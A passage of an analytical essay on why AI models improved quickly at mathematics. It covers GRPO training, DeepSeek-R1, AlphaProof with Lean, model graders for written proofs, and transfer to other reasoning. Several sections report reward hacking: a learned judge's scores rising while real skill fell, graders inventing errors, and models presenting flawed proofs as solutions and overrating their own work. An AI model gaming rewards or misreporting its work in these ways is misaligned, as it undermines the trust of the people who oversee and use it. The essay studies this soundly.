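The size of each adjustment depends on a second formula, simplified here:

**objective = min(r × A, capped r × A) − β × drift**

A is the advantage, and r is the updated model's probability of producing the attempt divided by the model's probability before the update. The cap stops a single lucky success from changing the model too much, because raising r past the cap brings no further gain. Drift measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, which let the model change a great deal over the run.

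### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage formula gives no attempt an advantage over any other and the model learns no mathematics from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
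| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore matters a lot, but the model has to produce one first. With DeepSeek's groups of 16, a model that solves a problem one time in a thousand will have at least one success in only about 2% of its groups. The figure rises to 15% for a model that succeeds one time in a hundred, and to 81% for one that succeeds one time in ten. Checking takes the same amount of work in all three cases, but the weakest model would waste nearly all its attempts.

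Automatic checking can't explain the progress by itself. Programs could already compare final answers in 2021, when researchers released GSM8K and MATH, but the models of the time rarely solved hard problems. DeepSeek-V3-Base was much more capable. It answered 15.6% of the questions on the 2024 AIME correctly before any reinforcement learning, and after 10,400 training steps the resulting model, R1-Zero, averaged 77.9%.

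The model's answers also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had written examples of self-correction for this training. Attempts in which the model caught its own errors presumably reached the right answer more often, so the training reinforced them.

### What the training cost

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The run took 512 graphics processors a little over eight days. Guo and colleagues estimated its cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, which is about four cents per attempt. The later stages that turned R1-Zero into R1 brought the total to $294,000.

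Human graders spending one minute per attempt would have needed about 89,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work, to grade 5.3 million attempts. Training would also have had to wait for their grades at every step.

The $294,000 excludes staff, preliminary experiments on smaller models and the training of DeepSeek-V3-Base. It is roughly what a laboratory that already has a large model would spend to add this kind of reasoning.

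DeepSeek chose not to use another model as the judge for reasoning tasks, because a model that trains against a fallible judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen with a learned judge of helpfulness, when the scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. It therefore limited such judges to the final 400 steps of the last stage of R1's training, which covered general conversation as well as reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, interprets the order of the stages similarly, with simple rules building up fragile reasoning skills before training introduces learned judges.

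R1 also gives some evidence on why mathematics might be cheaper to improve than commercial programming. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3, a conversational model built on the same base:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests (share of human entrants beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |

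Skill at contest programming improved along with mathematics, but skill at repairing real software, which is closest to what companies buy, improved much less. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating them takes so long that it slows the whole training process.

If money had been the only consideration, DeepSeek would have favoured the third row. Instead, it concentrated its training on tasks that could be checked quickly, and made its largest gains on them. The comparison doesn't prove that a model learns more from a mathematics problem than from a software bug, because DeepSeek trained much less on bugs.

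Even contest programming took more preparation than mathematics, because checking a program requires a set of tests that catches wrong programs rather than one stored answer. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites, but the original tests were not public. It had a model write new ones, removed tests that correct programs failed, and then chose those that exposed wrong programs.

### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

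Lean can check a proof even if nobody has proved the statement before, so it doesn't need a stored answer to compare against. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around this ability. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and appeared in Nature 16 months after the system's silver-medal score.

AlphaProof is built around a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The network reads the current state of a proof, meaning what is known so far and what remains to be shown. It then estimates how many steps are left and suggests which tactics to try next. Tactics are instructions in Lean, such as `use a + b + 1` and `ring` in the earlier proof about odd numbers.

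The network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of individual proof steps from Mathlib, a human-written library of formal mathematics. The tactics in those examples totaled only about 5 million tokens, or one for every 60,000 tokens of code and text in the first stage.

Formal problems were too scarce for training by trial and error, so the team made its own. It trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Each problem produced many statements because the system translated it in several ways, then again as the system improved.

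AlphaProof then repeated the following loop:

1. A scheduling program picked a statement and told the system either to prove it or to disprove it.
2. The system searched for a proof, trying the network's suggested tactics in Lean and following the most promising branches.
3. Lean accepted a complete proof or disproof, or the system ran out of its computing allowance.
4. The network trained on the steps of the successful attempts. The system discarded the failures.

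The scheduling program favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. It gave lower priority to statements that AlphaProof always proved or never solved. GRPO's formula has much the same effect, since a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong leaves the model unchanged.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again on the problem itself. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof ran the same loop on them until it could prove the original. Each of its three Olympiad solutions in 2024 took two to three days of this training. DeepSeek's method couldn't be used this way on a new problem, because there would be no stored answer. It would need a weaker guide, such as the answer the model gives most often.

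### Cheap checks, expensive search

AlphaProof shows that automatic checking does not always make training cheap. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips), and the main training loop took another 80,000. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each of its processors, the two together would cost about $8.6 million, nearly 30 times the figure for R1. This is only a rough comparison because the chips are different and Google did not publish a price.

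Solving a new problem could also be expensive. Hubert and colleagues tested the trained system on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry:

| Computing per problem | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% |

The second row took 360 times as much computing as the first and added about 10 percentage points. The last row would cost about $24,000 per problem at the same assumed price. Nearly all of this money pays for attempts, most of which fail. Hubert and colleagues wrote that training on this scale was probably beyond most academic groups.

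Lean is free, so every group could use the same checker, but some could spend far more on attempts than others. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from April 2025 that learned to break a theorem into smaller goals, solved 5.3% of a set of Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the same set using two TPU-minutes per problem.

The gap did not last. By 30 September 2026, several systems had reported solving all 672 problems in the Lean version of PutnamBench, according to leaderboard entries listed in *Numina Fuse* (2026). They included Aleph Prover and a system from NEAR AI that used DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose model. Midas Prover reported the same score without being given the answers in the problem statements. These are the developers' own results on old competition problems, many of which have published solutions. Lean can rule out faulty proofs, but its checks don't show whether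 a system came up with the idea for a proof or learned it from training data.

### Where automatic checks fail

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, but that statement may mistranslate the original mathematics. For example, someone might translate a fact about subtraction as "for all natural numbers a and b, (a − b) + b = a". This is false in Lean, although it looks true, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 5, not 3.

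The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a translation assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a worthless proof. Hubert and colleagues found statements in miniF2F that were false or had contradictory assumptions, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof.

Translation errors did little harm in training. A badly translated statement is still a formal problem that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the network can learn from either result. The errors matter much more when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translation system correctly translated only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems on its first try, and only 33% of those in combinatorics. Even the experts who translated that year's contest spent the whole first day on one problem without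 success.

Final-answer problems have a different weakness, since a lucky guess passes the check. At the 2024 Olympiad, several problems required contestants to find an answer and then prove it. Google DeepMind had Gemini produce 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct one was always among them. Gemini had not proved any of them, so AlphaProof still had to disprove the wrong candidates and prove the right one. It quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1, but only 7% for Problem 6.

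Luck does limited damage in training because, over many problems, it favours good and bad reasoning about equally. Shortcuts that usually work do more damage. For example, a model might calculate the first four cases of a problem, spot a pattern and assume that it continues. In competition problems it often does, so the program keeps rewarding the habit. GRPO makes this worse because it gives every step of a successful attempt the same advantage, including wrong or unnecessary steps. A model trained this way can become very good at final answers and still be unable to write a proof.

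It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was new ability. A score of 15.6% could mean that DeepSeek-V3-Base solved about a sixth of the questions every time and never solved the rest, or that it solved most of them occasionally. In the second case, reinforcement learning may mainly have made the model reliable at things it could already do. Guo and colleagues lean towards the second view. They say that earlier training on mathematics and code let the model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. The web pages used in that earlier training included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

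If that is right, the $202,000 run was cheap partly because the base model had already gained much of the skill in its own, far more expensive training. The improvement is still just as useful, since a model that is right four times in five is worth much more than one that is right one time in six. But automatic checking deserves less of the credit for it.

### The archives

The cost was probably also low because mathematicians and teachers had spent decades writing problems, solutions and textbooks, and had made much of this material public. DeepSeek did not have to pay anyone to invent the roughly 26,000 mathematics questions it used for reinforcement learning, because it took them from exams and from competitions ranging from regional contests to the Olympiad.

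Checking then made it possible to get more training data from the archive. After the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek had the model solve problems repeatedly and kept only solutions with correct answers. This helped produce about 395,000 mathematical examples for the next stage, nearly half of the examples used there.

The saving from automatic checking is hard to separate from the saving from archives of solved problems, because checking a final-answer problem requires an answer from the archive. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes tasks that come with their own check, such as a programming task that includes tests, from competition mathematics, which is checkable only if someone has already solved the problem and recorded the answer.

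AlphaProof comes closer to separating the effect of automatic checking from that of a large supply of problems, since it had a perfect checker for proofs but very few formal problems. Making up for that shortage took more computing than the main training loop, and the system still needed a million existing problems to translate into formal ones. Written proofs, by contrast, are plentiful in textbooks and competition archives, but DeepSeek left them out of R1's reinforcement learning because checking their correctness was too hard.

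## Does cheap checking also explain the written proofs of 2025?

The gold-medal proofs of July 2025 are the hardest case for the idea that AI's mathematics was easy to improve because it was easy to check. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models wrote the proofs in ordinary language, which no program could certify. Only four months earlier, models that excelled at problems requiring just a final answer had done very badly at writing proofs.

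### The USA Mathematical Olympiad test

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six proof problems, each worth seven points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on the March 2025 problems within hours of the problems' release, then added newer models over the following months, for a total of eleven. Each model attempted every problem four times. The researchers asked for a full proof and warned the models that skipping important steps would lower the grade.

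Four people marked the proofs, and each had been on a national Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently. The USAMO doesn't publish its mark schemes, so they wrote their own, drawing on solutions they had found on an online forum and checked. They did not know which model had written each proof in the first batch, but the anonymity was incomplete for the five models added later.

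Petrov and colleagues also tried using language models as graders. They gave each one the mark scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading. The table shows average scores out of 42 for seven of the eleven models:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
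| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The human graders gave the four models missing from the table 2.0 or less. Of the 168 attempts by the seven weakest models, only one earned full marks. Even the best score was only 30%. Scores were much higher on final-answer problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got about a quarter of the points here, scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME.

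Some of the better scores may also overstate the models' ability, because o3, o4-mini and the May version of R1 came out after the problems and forum solutions were online. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro as an earlier release. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, puts the best score by a model released before the contest at just under 5%, which would exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro because it scored higher.

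The most common error was faulty logic, including steps that the model called trivial when the whole proof depended on them. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, a shortcut that training on final answers tends to reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes cited theorems that the graders could not find. People who fail an Olympiad problem usually know it, but the models nearly always presented their attempts as solutions.

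One mistake came almost directly from training models on final answers. Many models put an answer in a box for a checking program to find, even when the problem had no final answer. Problem 5 asked for all positive integers with a certain property. QwQ correctly found that these were the even numbers, but then reasoned that it should give a single integer and boxed 2.

The model graders were no more reliable than the writers. o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the human graders did. o4-mini's scores were closer to the human graders', but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. So in the spring of 2025 a laboratory could not use an unmodified public model to judge proofs in training.

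### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their proofs

The fullest account of OpenAI's work is *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The core team was Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, and Brown said Wei had done most of it. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the team pushed for about two months to be ready for the Olympiad. Many colleagues doubted the method, and about two months before the contest one told Brown he would take two-to-one odds against a gold medal.

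"Three people for two months" understates the effort, because the team relied on OpenAI's existing models, training systems and computing infrastructure. Wei also belonged to a standing group called MathGen, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Still, the short final push suggests that reaching gold took little extra work once these resources were in place.

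Wei said the team first got excited by progress on tasks that are hard to verify, after a period when most reinforcement learning had relied on automatic checks. The team also let the model think for hours instead of minutes and ran many lines of reasoning in parallel. Brown had spent years on systems that played only poker or the board game Diplomacy, and he didn't want to build another specialized system. The team passed over Lean for the same reason. Wei considered it too narrow, since people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalize.

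The three former medallists marked the finished proofs, so their marking doesn't explain how the model learned. Brown has said that such a proof takes an expert hours to grade. Even at one hour each, grading as many attempts as R1-Zero made in training would have taken about 2,600 years of full-time work. OpenAI may have used far fewer attempts, but people still seem unlikely to have graded most of them. Hsu told Scientific American that the project had involved "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". The most likely interpretation is that another model did much of the grading, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

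Google DeepMind's announcement was similarly brief about training. Besides giving Deep Think worked solutions and hints, Google had trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques, using more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The theorem-proving data could have been written proofs, Lean proofs or both. If much of the data was Lean proofs, automatic checking contributed to Google's result even though the final proofs were in ordinary language.

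Neither company disclosed how it judged whether a written proof was correct during training, how many drafts its system wrote per problem, or how it chose among them. These details would settle whether cheap checking explains the medals. Without them, the best available evidence comes from laboratories that later published their methods.

### How to train a model to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one model to grade written proofs and then used it to train another to write them. DeepSeek started with 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of competitions. One of its existing models wrote and revised proofs for these problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a mostly sound one with small gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0.

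DeepSeek then trained the grader by reinforcement learning. For each proof, the grader had to list any problems and give a score, and its reward was:

**reward = format × (1 − |grader's score − expert's score|)**

The format score is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert gave a proof 0, a grader that also gives it 0 gets a reward of 1, one that gives it 0.5 gets 0.5, and one that gives it 1 gets 0. This makes proof grading much like a final-answer problem, because the expert's score is the stored answer and a program can compare the grader's score with it without understanding the proof.

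A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing errors that don't exist. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the quality of the grader's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second grader on those scores to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the first grader's score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's verdict. The average quality of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the second grader produced those quality figures, so they are not independent evidence.

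With the graders ready, DeepSeek trained the model that writes proofs. It had to produce a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward was:

**reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)**

The assessment score depends on whether the model's verdict on its own proof matches the grader's and whether its stated reasons are sound. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the assessment identifies the flaws, and nothing if it rates the proof correct. This discourages presenting flawed proofs as correct, which was so common in the USAMO test.

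As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and the grader needed harder examples. DeepSeek found that it could label these automatically by running the grader many times on each proof. If several runs reported a serious problem and the second grader confirmed it, the proof got the low score. If no run found a genuine problem, the proof got 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human labelling altogether in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

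The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These results call for some caution because DeepSeek's own experts marked the proofs and the problems had been public for months. The MathArena project ran a better test by applying the same search procedure to a related DeepSeek model and submitting its solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the official graders gave it 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants.

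These scores took a lot of checking. For each hard problem, DeepSeek's model began with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, for 4,096 assessments. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. Such checking is still far cheaper than employing mathematicians, but it takes much more computation than comparing two integers.

### A second system, and a blind spot

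NVIDIA used a similar method for the 2026 Olympiad and published most of the details. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two specialised versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. NVIDIA trained one on about 415,000 examples written by a DeepSeek model, about 70% of which involved grading proofs or checking a grader's work. It trained the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, with a reward largely copied from DeepSeekMath-V2 but without the self-assessment part.

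For reinforcement learning, NVIDIA used 128 machines to write proofs, 128 to update the model and 16 to judge the proofs. Judging therefore took roughly 6% of the computing. In training, at least, a model needed much less computing to judge a proof than to write one.

Official graders gave the system's proofs 30 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one more than it needed for gold. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA's graders had put the total at about 32, and all of the excess came from those two problems. A jury of models that played no part in the contest run also scored those two problems too high.

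The agreement between the two sets of graders matters because this method relies on repetition. NVIDIA's search accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct 16 times in a row. Suppose each judgment misses a certain error half the time. If the misses are independent, all 16 judgments will miss it only once in 65,536 cases. But if the graders share a blind spot, all 16 may miss it every time, and more checking won't help, a weakness Lean doesn't have. A model trained with other models as graders may therefore stop improving once its errors become too subtle for them to detect, most likely on the hardest problems.

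### Did the written proofs depend on cheap checking?

The written proofs can be read as showing that cheap checking was never necessary. Wei wrote that progress on Olympiad proofs meant going beyond training with clear-cut, verifiable rewards. The USAMO results partly support him, because they show that training on final answers was not enough to produce good proofs. Several of the models tested could match top students on final-answer problems, yet most of the models earned almost nothing for their proofs, and the boxed answers suggest that their training had taught them some bad habits.

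But the earlier training may still have been needed. A proof with one serious gap can score zero even if the writer has most of the required skills, so the low scores don't show that this training was useless. Both published systems built on it or something close to it. DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned from worked reasoning in mathematics and code. NVIDIA chose training problems that its model could already solve in one to three of four attempts, so, as with R1, the model must have had some successes before this training started.

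The other reading is that judging a proof remained easier than finding one, even without a program to check it. In MathArena's test on the 2025 Olympiad problems, Balunovic and colleagues had each of six public models write 32 proofs per problem and then pick the best by judging them in a knockout tournament. The highest score was 38%, for GPT-5. A human grader who looked at some of the rejected drafts estimated that the scores would probably have been below 10% without this selection. That is one person's estimate from a partial sample, but it suggests that the models could recognise a better proof much more often than they could write one.

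Model graders did very badly in the USAMO test, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks were different. Choosing the better of two proofs is easier than deciding whether a single proof deserves seven points or none, because a grader that is too generous to both can still prefer the right one. Shao and colleagues thought that existing models passed bad written proofs too often to have a useful advantage at judging them, and that DeepSeek had to create this advantage through training.

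By 2026 the advantage was easier to find. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that on that year's USAMO, GPT-5.4's grades for three models were all within one percentage point of the final scores after human review. The reviewers worked from automated grades, which may have made the agreement look better than it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded less accurately, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66% where the reviewers settled on 47%. The MathArena team also altered results from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, but many other models did so less than 20% of the time. A model can grade proofs decently when asked and still fail to notice that the statement it is trying to prove is false.

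On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better, with one correction. Checking by program can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't work on written proofs. Progress seems to depend on how easy it is to get a reliable judgment, and a program is only the easiest way to get one. Mathematicians can score a limited number of proofs, and a grader can learn from those scores and then judge many more. This works because mathematicians mostly agree about whether a proof is correct. Wei made the same point when he said that it is easier to reach consensus on a proof than on a poem.

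That broader explanation is also easier to misuse. If "easy to check" comes to mean anything a model has learned to grade, then no success could count against the explanation. An overly broad definition of demand has the same problem. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how easy a task is to check before AI improves at it, for example by recording how long experts take to judge an attempt and how often they agree.

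### What would separate the two readings

The most direct test would start with two copies of a model trained only to predict text. One copy would first train on final-answer problems with automatic checks, and then both would train on written proofs with the same grader and the same total computing. If the copy without the first stage did as well, automatic checking would have been unnecessary. Researchers would need to choose the starting model carefully, because web pages now contain many solutions written by models trained with automatic checks, and a model that learned from those pages would already have some of the benefit.

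A laboratory could also train several copies of the same model with graders that pass 5%, 20% and 50% of flawed proofs, and compare how much each copy improves. If the copies improve by about the same amount, reliable checking matters less than the second reading implies. If progress stops once the grader passes too many flawed proofs, then much of the improvement depends on reliable checking.

One could also apply the whole method to a subject in which experts often disagree, such as literary criticism, with the same number of expert scores and the same amount of computing. Equal progress there would be strong evidence that OpenAI's general methods mattered more than anything special about mathematics.

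OpenAI and Google could settle much of the question for the 2025 medals by publishing how they rewarded written proofs in training. If they used a grader trained on experts' scores, that would support the second reading, especially if the models had first learned from final-answer problems. That reading would be much harder to defend if the models had learned to write proofs without any dependable way of judging them.

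## Does training on mathematics improve other reasoning?

A laboratory would have good reason to train models on proofs that nobody buys if this also improved their performance on work that customers pay for. This benefit is the spillover in the simple model of a laboratory's choice. Expecting spillover was enough to motivate the work, so researchers' beliefs help explain why laboratories worked on mathematics. Experiments are needed to tell whether those beliefs were correct.

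### What OpenAI's researchers expected

In April 2026, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu of OpenAI argued on the company's podcast that training on mathematics helps with other reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck argued that proofs demand what a generally intelligent system needs. A proof can take hours, days or even years of consistent reasoning, and one mistake ruins it, so a system that can manage long proofs must find and fix its own errors. The researchers want to apply this ability to fields such as biology and materials science. Bubeck compared it with schooling, where students learn mathematics because it forces them to think logically, even though few will later write proofs.

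He also said that OpenAI's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow. This is a separate claim, because developers might use the methods they developed for geometry to train a model in chemistry even if learning geometry does not itself make a model better at chemistry.

The podcast came nine months after OpenAI's gold-medal score, so it is weak evidence of what the company expected when it first invested in mathematics. But it fits the Olympiad team's earlier decision not to use Lean because the team wanted a general system. Google DeepMind's move from AlphaProof in 2024 to a version of Gemini in 2025 would fit the same belief, but the company could also have switched for convenience, since Gemini could read the problems without anyone translating them.

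### Measuring transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared each of more than 20 open reasoning models with the model it was trained from. It used four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning, and four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage.

To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index:

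**gain on a test = (score after − score before) / score before**

**index = 100 × average gain on the other tests / average gain on the mathematics tests**

An index of 100 means that a model improved as much, in relative terms, elsewhere as in mathematics. A negative index means that the model got worse elsewhere.

The models differed in size, training data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained both on the same 47,000 or so mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means that it imitated worked solutions, in this case ones written by a larger Qwen model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers. The scores are percentages:

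| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH (500-problem sample) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
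| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| **Little reasoning** | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on all twelve tests. The other copy did nearly as well on the AIME and MATH, but got worse at programming and at all four tests that need little reasoning.

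The first copy's gains on those last four tests were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.516. Its gains on the mathematics tests averaged 1.759. The first average is 29.3% of the second, so the index is 29.3.

That number overstates the improvement. CoQA accounts for 88% of the total gain behind it, because its starting score was so low that an extra 18 points counted as a 182% gain. The same 18 points on IFEval would have counted as a 26% gain. Without CoQA, the index falls to about 5.

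The index for other reasoning has the same problem. Huan and colleagues put it at 79.6 (the scores in the table give about 84), but it drops to about 15 without ACPBench. The starting score of 10.7 on that test is also doubtful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same base model. The two teams may have set up the test differently, but a gap that large suggests that the model in Huan and colleagues' experiment often gave answers the marking program couldn't read. If so, much of the apparent improvement in planning came from learning to format answers correctly.

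The more believable gains are 15 points in graduate science, 11 in programming and 3 on healthcare exams. These are real benefits for a model trained only on mathematics, but they are much smaller than its 43-point gain on the 2024 AIME.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed at mathematics fail to transfer their gains. Their figures support this only for tests that need little reasoning, where all nine models trained by imitation had a negative transfer index. On tests of other reasoning, 14 of the 15 models with published figures had a positive index. A few of these had also trained on other subjects, so their scores don't measure transfer from mathematics alone.

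### Why imitation does more harm

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do things it already did sometimes, while imitation pushes it to write more like another model, whatever the subject.

Huan and colleagues showed the difference by asking the trained models to write a resignation email. They then counted the tokens that would not have been the original model's first choice, and found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. The model trained by imitation used many words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which help in solving a hard equation but not in writing an email.

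This may also explain some of the worst scores in the table. A model that guessed on HaluEval, where it has to say whether content is false, should get about half the questions right. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model no longer answered in the expected form. It may still be able to recognize false content, though a customer would find it useless for the task.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of teaching a model mathematics. They trained some models themselves, used published ones for the rest, and compared each with a similar model that had skipped the mathematical training:

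| Training | Models | General reasoning tests on which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 |
| | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 |
| Imitation of answers in science, engineering and mathematics | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| Imitation of short mathematical solutions | Two models trained by Zhou and colleagues | 2 of 8 each |
| Imitation of long solutions with self-correction | LIMO | 6 of 6 |
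| | s1.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Four SimpleRL models | 3 or 4 of 4 |

The counts give the same weight to a rise of half a point as to a rise of eighteen, and the starting models differ between rows. Even so, training on short solutions clearly produced the worst results. LIMO was trained on only 817 mathematical examples, yet its score on a set of logic-grid puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%.

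Zhou and colleagues then tested whether solution length mattered. They kept the questions used to train s1.1, which were mostly mathematical, and had GPT-4o greatly shorten the answers. A model trained on the short versions did worse than the original model on five of the six general tests, so the mathematics in the questions can't have been enough to produce the benefit. The longer answers seem to have taught the model to keep working on a problem, check itself and try another approach. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, LIMO's answers averaged about 2,300 tokens, compared with about 410 for the original model.

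LIMO also shows why the two papers can seem to disagree about imitation. Huan and colleagues gave it an index of 16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for tests that need little reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and reasoning, so they found only the benefit.

Training a model to imitate answers may be harmless if the model wrote those answers itself. *ROSS* (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, further on mathematical answers it had generated. Its scores rose on every programming and instruction-following test in the comparison. Training on all its successful attempts raised these scores more than the selective method the paper proposes.

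### Which skills improve

Programming matters most for a commercial explanation, because customers pay for it. *Magistral* (2025), a technical report from the French company Mistral, describes a test of a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a similar test on a smaller model, using 5,000 problems. Cheng and colleagues reused the mathematical data from Huan and colleagues' experiment.

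| Source | Model | Programming score before | After mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 22.7 | 38.3 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B-IT | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 58.5 | 82.9 |

The rows use different tests, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. Most rows show a substantial gain. Google's Gemma is the exception, and on a second programming test its score fell from 24.4 to 21.0. But Gemma had gained only two points on the MATH sample, so it had little new skill to transfer. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found a clearer negative result, in which training on mathematics helped with puzzles but made programming worse.

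Results for science vary more. On GPQA, Huan and colleagues' model gained 15 points, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model gained 5, and their Gemma model lost 2. Yin and colleagues' model scored 43.4% both before and after training.

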